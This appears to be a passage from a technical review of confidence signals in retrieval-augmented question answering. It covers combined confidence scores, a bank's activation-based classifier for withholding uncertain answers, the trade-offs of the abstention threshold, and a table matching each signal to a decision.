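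The zeros are uncertain, partly because the groups are small. A single answer is too few to estimate a rate. With none right out of 19, the true rate could still be as high as about 15 percent, and with none right out of 61, about 5 percent. The marking was also strict, rejecting "Wichita, Kansas" where the answer key had "Wichita", so some of the answers in these groups may have been right in substance.

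In all four tests, the combined score separated right from wrong answers less well than certainty alone. Answer-source similarity had AUROCs of only .353 and .374 for Claude's answers, which Kamthan attributes to comparing answers of a few words with long passages. The spread of the relevance scores had AUROCs from .429 to .594. Kamthan first subtracted the spread, assuming it meant a confused search, but later found that adding it worked better.

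Some of the published results seem to come from an earlier, uncorrected version of the formula. With the final weights, the combined score cannot exceed about .81, so at a threshold of .90 every question should have gone through all three rounds, but the Qwen model averaged 1.27 rounds. The combination may therefore deserve another test.

In *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025) estimate confidence from the model's activations. They work at the bank Capital One, where customer support staff use a RAG system to look up procedures. Their classifier takes the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for each token of the finished answer, with the question and the documents in the prompt, and learns from answers that experts had checked. It reached an AUROC of .772, compared with .663 for a measure based on token probabilities and .634 for a model that checks whether the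 documents support the answer, after fine-tuning on the task.

Without the classifier, 90 percent of the system's answers were right. Withholding the 30 percent with low scores raised this to 95 percent of the remaining answers. Out of 1,000 answers, that prevents about 65 of the 100 errors but also withholds about 234 right answers. A looser threshold, which withholds 14 percent of answers, prevents about 49 errors and withholds about 95 right answers.

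We can use the rule from the start of this section to choose between the two thresholds. With *k* at 4, showing every answer would score 500 points, the strict threshold about 526 and the loose one about 600. The strict threshold is better only if a mistake loses roughly nine times as many points as a right answer earns, and that nine could be off by several because the published percentages are rounded. A bank may well set the penalty that high, but a developer who simply aimed for 95 percent accuracy would be assuming such a penalty without noticing.

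The classifier responds to the documents. When Huang and colleagues left only the top document in the prompt, the share of answers it withheld rose from 29.9 to 47.5 percent. But they treated the search as correct and did not measure its errors separately, although its top ten results missed the right passage for 16 percent of questions. Nobody outside the bank can check the data. The method also needs a second pass through the model for each answer, and the classifier must be retrained for each new model. The researchers did not test the score gap or any other retrieval score alongside the activations, so we don't know whether adding one would have helped.

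### Matching the signal to the decision

| Decision | Signal that bears on it | Evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to search | Closed-book confidence, where documents often spoil right answers | Dong and colleagues gained up to 5.1 points over the best simple policy with Wikipedia searches and a budget of at least one passage | Little to gain where documents rarely do harm; the extra model call can cost more time than it saves |
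| How many passages to read | The retriever's similarity scores | Dong and colleagues measured AUROCs of .69 and .61 in two settings | No advantage in their other settings |
| Whether the search found a relevant passage | The score gap | Holdcroft and colleagues found it better than the top score in all three groups of datasets | Weaker on questions that need reasoning; the threshold may not suit a new collection |
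| Whether the passages contain an answer | A sufficiency check | Joren and colleagues improved on self-rated confidence by adding one | Accepts false passages |
| Whether to show the finished answer | Confidence measured with the documents in the prompt | Huang and colleagues raised accuracy from 90 to 95 percent | Withholds many right answers; Liu and colleagues found stated confidence at chance when passages conflict |
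| How cautious to be | The cost of a mistake, through *k*/(*k* + 1) | Do Rosario and colleagues found that the most cautious of three products scored lowest at *k* = 4 | Needs checked answers to turn a score into a probability |
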